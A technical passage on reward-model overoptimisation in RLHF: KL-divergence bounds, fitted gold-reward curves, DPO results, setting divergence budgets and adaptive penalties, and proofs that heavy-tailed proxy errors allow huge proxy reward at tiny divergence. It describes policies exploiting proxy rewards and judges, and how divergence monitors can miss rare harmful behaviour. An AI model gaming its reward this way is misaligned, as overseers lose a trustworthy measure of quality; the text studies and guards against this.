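| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

Best-of-n comes within about 10% of the limit. The optimal policy for the penalised objective reaches it exactly, since multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) shifts its mean by σ²/β and produces a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. In both cases, doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence, so researchers often plot reward against the square root of KL.

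The proof requires only that ln E_ρ[exp(t(r − μ))] is at most t²σ²/2. Distributions that meet this condition are called sub-Gaussian, and Mroueh proves the bound for all of them. This bound depends on how rewards are distributed under the reference model, so a better training algorithm cannot beat it. Rewards with heavier tails can exceed it, which is one way quality can fail at a small divergence.

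The bound applies to any score, including quality itself, and it also limits losses, because the sign of the score can be reversed. If quality is normally distributed under the reference, a policy 2 nats from the reference must have an average quality within two standard deviations of the reference's average. At 10 nats the limit is 4.5 standard deviations, which rules out very little.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

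To measure how quality changes as divergence grows, Gao and colleagues needed accurate averages at many levels of divergence. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and defined its score as the gold reward.

A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which response in each pair was preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards throughout. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold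 scores to have a variance of one.

As the policy moved away from the reference, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between methods and can vary with the proxy. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient of the same name.

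The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold reward would peak at 4 nats with a gain of 1, and the gain would return to zero at 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

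The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the new results accurately.

The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small divergences, because its slope is infinite at zero. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixed this but made the predictions at larger divergences substantially worse. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward with either method, so a developer could use these curves to predict the gold reward but not the gap between the two rewards.

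The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked the responses, the best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge".

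The riddle also illustrates the experiment's main limitation. Because the gold model's scores are treated as the truth, the experiment cannot detect when that model is wrong about what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the results may not carry over to human labellers because reward models can share errors. They also warn against extrapolating to more capable systems, since their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

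### What the coefficients represent

Gao and colleagues connect α with regressional Goodhart, the selection of responses that the proxy has overrated by chance. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The share of any gain in proxy reward that is real is then

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy reward is real. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, so the amount by which its slope exceeds α indicates how much of the selection favoured noise. But in this model the gold reward always rises with the proxy reward, so this kind of noise cannot explain the decline in gold reward.

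"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline, and therefore most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy might learn to reward length and keep doing so after longer answers stop being better. As the proxies grew larger, β fell smoothly, while in reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every proxy size. On this interpretation, a larger reward model helps mainly by reducing the harm done late in optimisation. This is plausible, but no experiment in the paper separates extremal from regressional Goodhart.

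Suppose a developer trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons k times during a run, with each stage covering an equal share of the distance d. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gold reward of β·d·ln k. Fresh comparisons would thus reduce the losses associated with β but not those associated with α. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

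Later work gives the coefficients a firmer meaning near the reference. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, studied the optimal policy for the penalised objective at small divergences. They prove that the gain in quality is approximately

A·√K + B·K

which has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The first coefficient is

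A = √2 × (standard deviation of quality) × (correlation between quality and proxy)

With a perfect correlation, the first term is exactly the bound σ√(2K). With a correlation of 0.5 it is half the bound.

The second coefficient, B, determines how the curve bends. If the proxy scores are symmetrically distributed, B is negative when responses with extreme scores, high or low, are worse than average. Both coefficients depend only on responses that the reference already produces, so the curve can begin to flatten before the policy produces anything unfamiliar. This complicates the view that β mostly reflects unfamiliar text.

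Choi and colleagues tested the formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items, then predicted how average quality would change if the remaining items were reweighted towards higher proxy scores. For the summaries, the actual gain at 0.10 nats averaged 0.215 points. The predictions were off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 without B.

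These tests stop at a divergence of 0.10 nats, about half that of best-of-2 sampling (0.19 nats). The ratings are good evidence that quality at first rises with the square root of divergence, but they don't show where it peaks.

### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward model and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started with better responses. If the peak generally occurred at the same divergence regardless of policy size, a developer could find it with a small policy and apply it to a larger one, but two sizes are weak evidence for that.

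The KL penalty resembled early stopping because runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence, and a larger penalty only made a run settle earlier on that curve. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. A team comparing runs by proxy reward at equal divergence would therefore favour the penalised run, although its responses were no better.

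PPO itself also keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy. This constraint slows the growth of divergence from the original model, and it appeared to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though the researchers could not explain why.

### Training without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and related methods also overoptimise, even though they train directly on recorded preferences without querying a separate reward model. This suggests that overoptimisation does not come only from querying a reward model about unfamiliar text.

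The researchers compared DPO with two variants, IPO and SLiC. All three methods measure how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference. DPO always rewards widening this margin, IPO targets a fixed margin, and SLiC stops rewarding further widening once the margin is large enough. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven penalty coefficients for each method. In place of the gold reward, they used the share of comparisons each model won when GPT-4 judged its summaries of 256 held-out posts against those in the dataset.

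Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as their divergence kept rising. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference and got worse almost immediately. IPO produced smaller divergences, and its win rates with the largest model declined little or not at all. These differences between model sizes contrast with Gao's result for two policies, although the training methods also differed.

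The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support plotting quality against √KL, but don't show which of the two curves is right. A smaller check with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue dataset also showed overoptimisation.

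Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured divergence with an approximation of forward KL instead of reverse KL: quality rose and then fell as divergence grew. Their measure was the average drop in the log-probability of the preferred summaries, which approximates forward KL because the reference model had already learned from such summaries.

Their explanation is that the preference data constrain the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model. One labeller prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the reverse. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives the first two responses equal probability, however small that probability is. The policy can therefore minimise the loss by splitting all the probability between those two, or by giving almost all of it to the third response, which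 no labeller has seen. In a small simulated example, all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

### Tests with newer models

Aouad and colleagues recently rebuilt Gao's set-up with stronger models, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, enough to run best-of-n to about 8 nats. They also reweighted the same responses by exp(r/β) to imitate the optimal policy for the penalised objective. The two methods gave similar results for how the best achievable gold reward depends on the amount of preference data, which matters for setting a divergence budget. But Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, so their results cannot confirm the curve for reinforcement learning.

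Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters for creative writing, using an online form of DPO that collects new preferences as the policy changes. Language models acting as judges picked one story from each pair. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings. The paper reports these as Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses as in chess.

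Several runs peaked and then declined. One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by the last step. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. Gao found that two sizes of policy peaked at the same divergence. These findings are compatible because policies of different sizes can diverge at different rates per step.

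In other runs, quality was still rising as divergence grew. When the researchers lowered the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, the best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, and the recorded divergence at the peak rose from 0.06 to 0.89. A developer who had treated the extra divergence as a sign of damage would have stopped too soon. The divergence figures had been smoothed before they were saved, and Raychev and colleagues say the figures do not establish a safe threshold.

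The gold ratings in this study also warrant caution, because the gold judge compared stories in pairs and so could not detect similarity across a checkpoint's outputs. In one setting with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the outputs from the highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line.

Later studies have therefore found the same rise and fall in quality with newer models and different training methods, though not in every run. The exact formulas have less support, because none of these studies repeats Gao's PPO runs and refits the reinforcement learning curve. The studies also tracked quality against divergence only in policies with at most 8 billion parameters, which are far too small to show where a current frontier model's quality would peak.

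### Why divergences from different methods are not comparable

Gao and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n before reaching the same gold reward, and also much further before the gold reward began to fall. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. For example, best-of-60,000 has a divergence of 10 nats, but a model trained another way to 10 nats is not necessarily the product of equally strong selection.

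Best-of-n can only choose among responses sampled from the reference model, and it cannot make any response more than n times as probable as it was under that model. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, though some of that growth may be unrelated to reward.

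Suppose the reference model begins 1% of its answers with "Sure", and training leads the policy to begin every answer that way. If nothing else changes, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, about the same as the divergence from choosing the best of 270 responses, but the quality of the answers would hardly change. Conversely, a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

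DPO also improves quality less than the theoretical optimum at the same divergence. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO, using one reward model to choose the preferred responses and another to measure quality. They estimated the effect by reweighting a fixed set of 32 candidate responses per prompt. At an average divergence of 0.04 nats, DPO gained 0.021 points and the optimal reweighting gained 0.042. If gains grow with the square root of divergence, the optimal reweighting would have needed about 0.01 nats to match DPO.

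Even a change within one family of methods can move the peak. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared standard DPO, IPO and KTO with versions that update the reference during training. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and measured its divergence from the original supervised model throughout. GPT-4 scored the responses for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

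At small divergences, the standard and updated versions scored about the same. At larger ones, the standard versions began to decline while the updated versions kept improving and reached a higher peak. A divergence limit based on the standard runs would have stopped the updated runs while they were still improving.

Proxy reward comes closer than divergence to a common scale for comparing optimisation methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. They still differed, because reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards and later reached a higher gold reward. The comparison also requires both methods to use the same reward model, so it can't include DPO, which does not have one.

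## Setting a divergence budget for a training run

The divergence at which quality peaks depends on the reward model, the preference data and the training method, so developers have to measure it on their own set-up. They run a pilot, score its checkpoints with an independent judge, fit a curve to the scores against divergence, and set the budget somewhat below the divergence at which the curve peaks.

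Some developers set no limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large reasoning projects from 2025 that trained without a KL penalty. One of them used rule-based rewards, which are usually harder to exploit than a learned reward model. With a learned reward, a budget limits the damage from optimising a faulty proxy, but the policy still optimises that proxy within the budget.

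### Running and scoring the pilot

The pilot should use the same reward model, prompts and algorithm as the planned run, with little or no KL penalty, so that it continues past peak quality. If it stops while quality is still rising, the developer has to guess where the decline begins. Checkpoints should be frequent early on, since many of the DPO runs that Rafailov and colleagues studied did best within the first quarter of a pass through the data. A pilot with a smaller policy takes less compute, but policy size made a large difference in those runs, so the result may not transfer to the planned run.

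Training statistics cannot replace the judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that quality can start to fall before the proxy reward levels off, and argues that a stopping rule needs a protected source of evidence about quality. Rafailov and colleagues checked whether the training loss, or the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses, predicted the policy's win rate. They found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO that arose only because larger models did better on both measures.

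The judge should also have different weaknesses from the reward model. If both favour long answers, the judge's scores will keep rising after human ratings would have started to fall, and the estimated peak will come too late. The best check is to have people rate at least a few checkpoints around the estimated peak.

Each score is also noisy. With 256 comparisons, as in Rafailov's experiments, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The best checkpoint may have scored highest by chance, so it is better to fit a curve through all the checkpoints' scores.

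### Finding the peak

The formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted are convenient here. Dividing the gain R by d, the square root of the KL divergence, turns both into straight lines:

best-of-n: R/d = α − β·d

reinforcement learning: R/d = α − β·ln d

Linear regression then gives α and β. Checkpoints very close to the reference should get little weight, because dividing by a small d magnifies the judge's noise.

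The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/(2β)

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β) and the divergence is α²/(4β²) nats. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β. One caption in Gao's paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β·ln d − β, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at the peak is β·d*. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β).

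The table shows both formulas evaluated with invented coefficients. Both use α = 1, with β = 0.2 for best-of-n and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 20.1 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Divergence where the gain returns to zero | 25 | 148 |
| Estimated peak if β is 10% too low | 7.7 | 35.0 |
| Estimated peak if β is 10% too high | 5.2 | 12.7 |
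| Share of peak gain at half the peak divergence | 91% | 95% |
| Share of peak gain at twice the peak divergence | 83% | 92% |

A small error in β can change the estimated peak substantially. For best-of-n, a peak at 6.25 nats corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses, and a 10% error in β changes that number to about 475 or 6,100, depending on the direction of the error. The estimate is more sensitive for reinforcement learning because β appears inside an exponential. The same 10% error puts the estimated peak anywhere from 13 to 35 nats.

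The estimated peak also depends on the choice of formula. Suppose the reinforcement learning curve in the table is the true one, and a developer fits the best-of-n formula to its values at 4 and 16 nats. The fitted curve peaks at 13 nats instead of 20. Rafailov and colleagues found that both formulas fitted their DPO results about equally well, so a developer using DPO should fit both and compare the peaks.

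These errors reduce the gain less than one might expect, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. In the reinforcement learning example, the gain is 1.782 at 16 nats and 1.781 at 25, a difference too small for any affordable judge to detect. A developer who underestimates β by 10% and so trains to 35 nats still gets 95% of the peak gain. Underestimating β by 20% raises the budget to 70 nats and reduces the gain to 70% of its peak.

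The flatness is also a good reason to set the budget well below the estimated peak. Half the estimated peak divergence is a reasonable starting point. If the estimate is right, the developer gives up 5% to 9% of the gain. If β was 20% too low in the reinforcement learning example, the budget is 35 nats instead of 70. A lower budget also leaves a margin in case the judge shares some of the reward model's errors. The developer can check how uncertain the peak is by refitting the curve to random resamples of the prompts and to pilots with different random seeds. If the estimates vary widely, the budget should be based on one of the lower ones.

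### When to recalibrate

A new reward model needs a new pilot run. In Gao's experiments, β fell as the proxy reward model grew, which moves the peak to a larger divergence, so keeping the old budget after switching to a larger reward model would stop training too early. After a switch to a weaker one, the old budget would allow too much divergence.

Seemingly minor changes to the training method also matter. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the relationship between win rate and divergence, but the win rate still declined at large divergences.

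*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening the KL penalty in stages. One resets the reference at the start of each stage, and the other keeps the original reference but divides the penalty coefficient by the stage number. If every stage converges, the two methods have the same optimal policy. Resetting the reference still worked better, which the paper attributes to the penalty keeping the policy near the good region reached in the previous stage. A budget calibrated with one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

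More preference data should also allow a larger budget, but how much larger is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though α and β did not change with the amount of data in a clear pattern. Using four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference to it.

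### How the budget grows with preference data

Aouad and colleagues looked for a rule connecting the budget to M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They assume a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of these responses is suitable.

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Combining this with the square-root bound for a policy at divergence K gives

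gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Extra divergence beyond K = ln(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the limit, because the amount of data then constrains it. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow like log(pM), so doubling the data adds 0.7 nats and multiplying it by 500 adds about 6.2.

The theory gives only a rough guide to the size of the increase. The gain that the researchers prove achievable depends on the logarithm of √M, not of M, and by that measure 500 times the data adds only 3.1 nats. The starting level is also uncertain because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 8.0 nats if p is 1% and 5.7 if it is 0.1%. The theory also treats responses as independent, so learning about one gives no information about another, whereas real reward models generalise between similar responses.

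The theory also does not show where quality begins to fall. The proxy in the proof makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and its average reward equals the average gold reward. Optimising it too far adds divergence without raising or lowering quality. A real reward model has errors that a policy can exploit, so quality may decline well before the data run out.

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues had their 70-billion-parameter gold model label 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

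For the smallest proxy, this peak gain closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). Log M fit almost as well (0.990), while the square root of M (0.803) and M itself (0.571) fit much worse. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fit slightly better than its square root. The two are hard to tell apart because ln M only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests on the noiseless data favoured the square root of log M.

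The researchers increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

These fits describe the height of the peak, but a budget requires the divergence at which the peak occurs, and the height does not determine that. A best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2 peaks at a gain of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, while one with α = 2 and β = 0.8 peaks at the same gain at 1.6 nats. The search also stopped at about 8 nats, so it could not have found a later peak, and it involved no trained policy. The log M rule is useful for judging whether a new dataset is likely to change the budget much, but the budget should still come from a pilot.

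### Fixed and adaptive penalties

A fixed KL penalty is the simplest way to aim for a budget. When rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the earlier formula for the optimal policy's divergence gives the penalty coefficient β that a budget of K nats needs:

β = σ/√(2K)

With σ = 1 and a budget of 8 nats, β is 0.25. This is only a starting value, since real training stops short of the optimal policy and rewards are not exactly normal.

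To reach a target divergence more reliably, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the coefficient during training. They computed the relative error

e = (KL − target) / target

limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and then updated the coefficient:

new β = β · (1 + 0.1·e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats and β is 0.1. At a divergence of 11 nats the error is 0.1, so β rises by 1% to 0.101. At 15 nats the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, and β rises by 2% to 0.102. Because no update can change β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The limit prevents a single noisy estimate from disrupting training, but a policy moving quickly can overshoot the target before β rises enough to restrain it.

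The rule also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, leaving the policy freer to move away from the reference. Using the whole budget as the target therefore encourages divergence up to that limit, even if quality peaks earlier.

Variants of this controller are still in use. *ClaHF* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies one to text classifiers and sets minimum and maximum values for β itself. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, aims to keep the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 per token. It uses a PID controller, a standard engineering design that responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error. The paper reports that this settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional controller. The lower limit on divergence makes explicit that the controller also pushes the policy away from the reference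 when the policy has moved too little.

### Stopping the run

A hard stop treats the budget as a maximum, so a run can also end earlier if the judge's scores start to fall.

The developer needs to measure divergence often enough to stop the run before it exceeds the budget. If divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did in Gao's unpenalised runs, a run that reaches 10 nats at step 1,000 will reach 12.1 nats by step 1,100. The developer can avoid the overshoot by keeping the last checkpoint whose divergence was below the budget.

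A stopping rule can also depend on how fast divergence grows. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a trial if the divergence rises by more than a set proportion at each of several consecutive steps, in order to abandon unstable settings early and save computing time. This rule is no substitute for a budget, because a run whose divergence grows slowly and steadily could pass the test and still go far beyond the peak in quality.

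*EvalStop* (2026) instead stops runs when their scores on separate evaluations show overoptimisation. In a simulation that mixed healthy runs with runs that exploited their rewards, 98% of the runs it flagged were bad, and it flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. Two simpler rules, one based on how much of the run was complete and the other on a plateau in the loss, either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many bad ones. The method has not been tested on real training records, but the result supports using a judge throughout the main run as well as in the pilot.

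### Limiting the reward instead

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) limit the proxy reward instead of the divergence. They find the "proxy point", the proxy reward beyond which quality begins to fall, then train the policy to reach that reward while staying as close to the reference as possible.

The method uses Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that training adjusts according to whether a constraint holds. If the reward is below its threshold, the reward's weight rises and training pushes the reward up. In the version that worked best, the weight can also become negative, so training pushes the reward back down if it goes too high. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that Ziegler's adaptive coefficient behaves the same way, with the target divergence as the threshold.

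They tested the method on GPT-2, which had to write the next line in everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched the real reply, and the other checked whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for quality, they averaged six other measures of wording and diversity. To find the proxy points, they trained policies on each reward alone, fitted a surface to the quality scores, and took its highest point. The best value for each reward depended on the other, so finding the thresholds separately gave worse results.

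The constrained policies ended with higher quality than ordinary PPO, even though PPO's reward weights came from the best of ten earlier runs. They also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered final quality, while setting them 10% too high pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. The researchers also tried adjusting the thresholds during one longer run, using occasional quality measurements. This worked well and saved a lot of computation, but they caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

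The experiment is small, and its quality measure was chosen to show overoptimisation, not to represent what people prefer. A threshold on proxy reward still has an advantage over a divergence budget, because proxy reward is easier to compare across training methods. But like a divergence budget, the threshold needs recalibrating when the reward model changes, and finding it requires access to an independent judge.

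*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward model and changes how training enforces the constraint. The original method used a smooth function to keep each weight between −1 and 1, which made the weights slow to respond, so this version clips them to that range instead.

A more basic problem is that the theory behind the original method guarantees good behaviour only for the average of the policies produced during training, while a developer releases just one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a method with a guarantee for the final policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing weights with a fixed penalty that applies only when a measure of harm exceeds its threshold. Neither paper sets a divergence budget,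 but a developer could use the same kind of penalty for one:

reward − λ · max(0, KL − budget)

where λ is the size of the penalty. Unlike Ziegler's controller, this gives the policy no push towards the budget when it is below it.

### What a controlled divergence still reveals

Holding the divergence at a target makes it much less useful as a monitor. If an adaptive penalty keeps every run at 10 nats, the divergence will be the same whether the reward model is sound or badly flawed. It shows that the controller is working but gives little information about the optimisation pressure from the reward.

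The penalty coefficient provides some of that information instead. If the rewards are normally distributed, holding the divergence at 10 nats takes a coefficient of 0.22 when their standard deviation is 1, and 0.45 when it is 2. A coefficient that keeps rising during training suggests that the policy is producing outputs that the reward model scores very highly. These may be a real improvement or an exploit, so they are worth inspecting.

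The developer should therefore record the coefficient alongside the divergence, and measure divergence on prompts the controller does not use. A controller can hold the average divergence on the training prompts steady while the policy moves much further from the reference model on other kinds of request.

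## How quality can fail at a small divergence

A policy can behave very badly on a few prompts, or in a few of its responses, and still have a small divergence, because divergence is an average over both. Those few responses can account for most of the harm, or for most of the error in a reward model.

### The divergence of a rare behaviour

Suppose the reference produces some harmful behaviour with probability q. Training raises that probability to ε and changes nothing else. The divergence is then

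KL(policy ‖ reference) = ε · ln(ε/q) + (1 − ε) · ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − q)]

The rarity of the behaviour affects the divergence only through a logarithm, which is multiplied by the small number ε. The table extends the earlier example of a behaviour that the reference model produces once in a million responses.

| Share of the policy's responses | Divergence (nats) | Best-of-n with a similar divergence |
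|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | below best-of-2 |
| 1% | 0.082 | below best-of-2 |
| 10% | 1.06 | best-of-7 |
| 100% | 13.8 | best of 2.7 million |

In the second row, the behaviour has become 10,000 times more common, yet the divergence is still less than the 0.19 nats that would come from choosing the better of two ordinary answers. At 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues once used, the policy could behave this way in about three-quarters of its responses.

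Ordinary drift makes the behaviour even harder to detect from the divergence. Suppose preference tuning has already moved a policy 10 nats from the reference in acceptable ways, and 1% of its responses then switch to the harmful behaviour. The divergence falls slightly, to 9.98 nats, because each harmful response has a log ratio of ln(0.01/0.000001), or 9.2, which is lower than the average for the responses it replaces.

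Averaging over prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them. If one prompt in 10,000 has a divergence of 50 nats and the rest are unchanged, the mean rises by 0.005 nats. A random test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of containing an affected prompt. Choosing test prompts for the uses that matter helps only if the developer guesses which topics are affected.

A change made outside the weights, such as a revised prompt, can go unmeasured. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system whose explanations passed a judge 23.1% of the time before a prompt revision and 80.0% of the time after it. The new prompt led the system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system did not become more precise at identifying defects. If a developer compared copies of the model from before and after the revision, using the old prompt for both, the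 divergence would be zero because the weights are the same.

### Why the square-root bound does not help

If quality is normally distributed under the reference model, the square-root bound limits the fall in average quality to 0.41 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.082 nats. This limit may not rule out serious damage.

However, response quality is not normally distributed when a few responses are disastrous. Suppose an ordinary response has a quality of 0 and a harmful one −1,000. If one in a million of the reference model's responses is harmful, the standard deviation of response quality is 1. If fine-tuning raises the harmful share to 1%, average quality falls by 10, or ten of the reference model's standard deviations.

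Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, took this kind of failure to its limit, for errors in the proxy reward. Their results depend on whether the errors are heavy-tailed. A random quantity X is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number s,

exp(s·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

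### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. To prove this, we shift the rewards so that their average under the reference is zero. We choose a number c and a larger threshold t, and let Q(t) be the reference's probability of scoring above t. We then build a policy that scores above t with probability c/t, keeping the reference's relative probabilities among responses above t and among those below it.

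Responses that score above t contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the average reward. The average of the rest tends to zero as t grows, so the policy's average reward is at least c in the limit.

The divergence has two parts:

(1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − Q(t))] + (c/t) · ln[(c/t)/Q(t)]

The first part tends to zero because both probabilities in it tend to 1. The second part is at most (c/t)·ln[1/Q(t)], since c/t is below 1. If the tail is heavy, then for any positive number a, Q(t) is larger than exp(−a·t) once t is large enough. Then ln[1/Q(t)] is less than a·t, so the second part is less than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence tends to zero for every c.

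The next table follows a reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the reference, for x above 1.

| Threshold | Reference's chance of exceeding it | Policy's chance | Gain in average reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.151 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 0.005 |

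The reward rises a hundredfold from each row to the next, while the divergence falls. The policy exploits the reward model less often, but each exploit yields far more reward.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result from reward distributions to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can multiply the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the response's reward. The divergence between the policy and the reference model then equals the divergence between their reward distributions.

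If true quality is light-tailed under the reference model, the policy's average quality must approach the reference's as the divergence tends to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy is no better than the model it started from, which the paper calls "catastrophic Goodhart".

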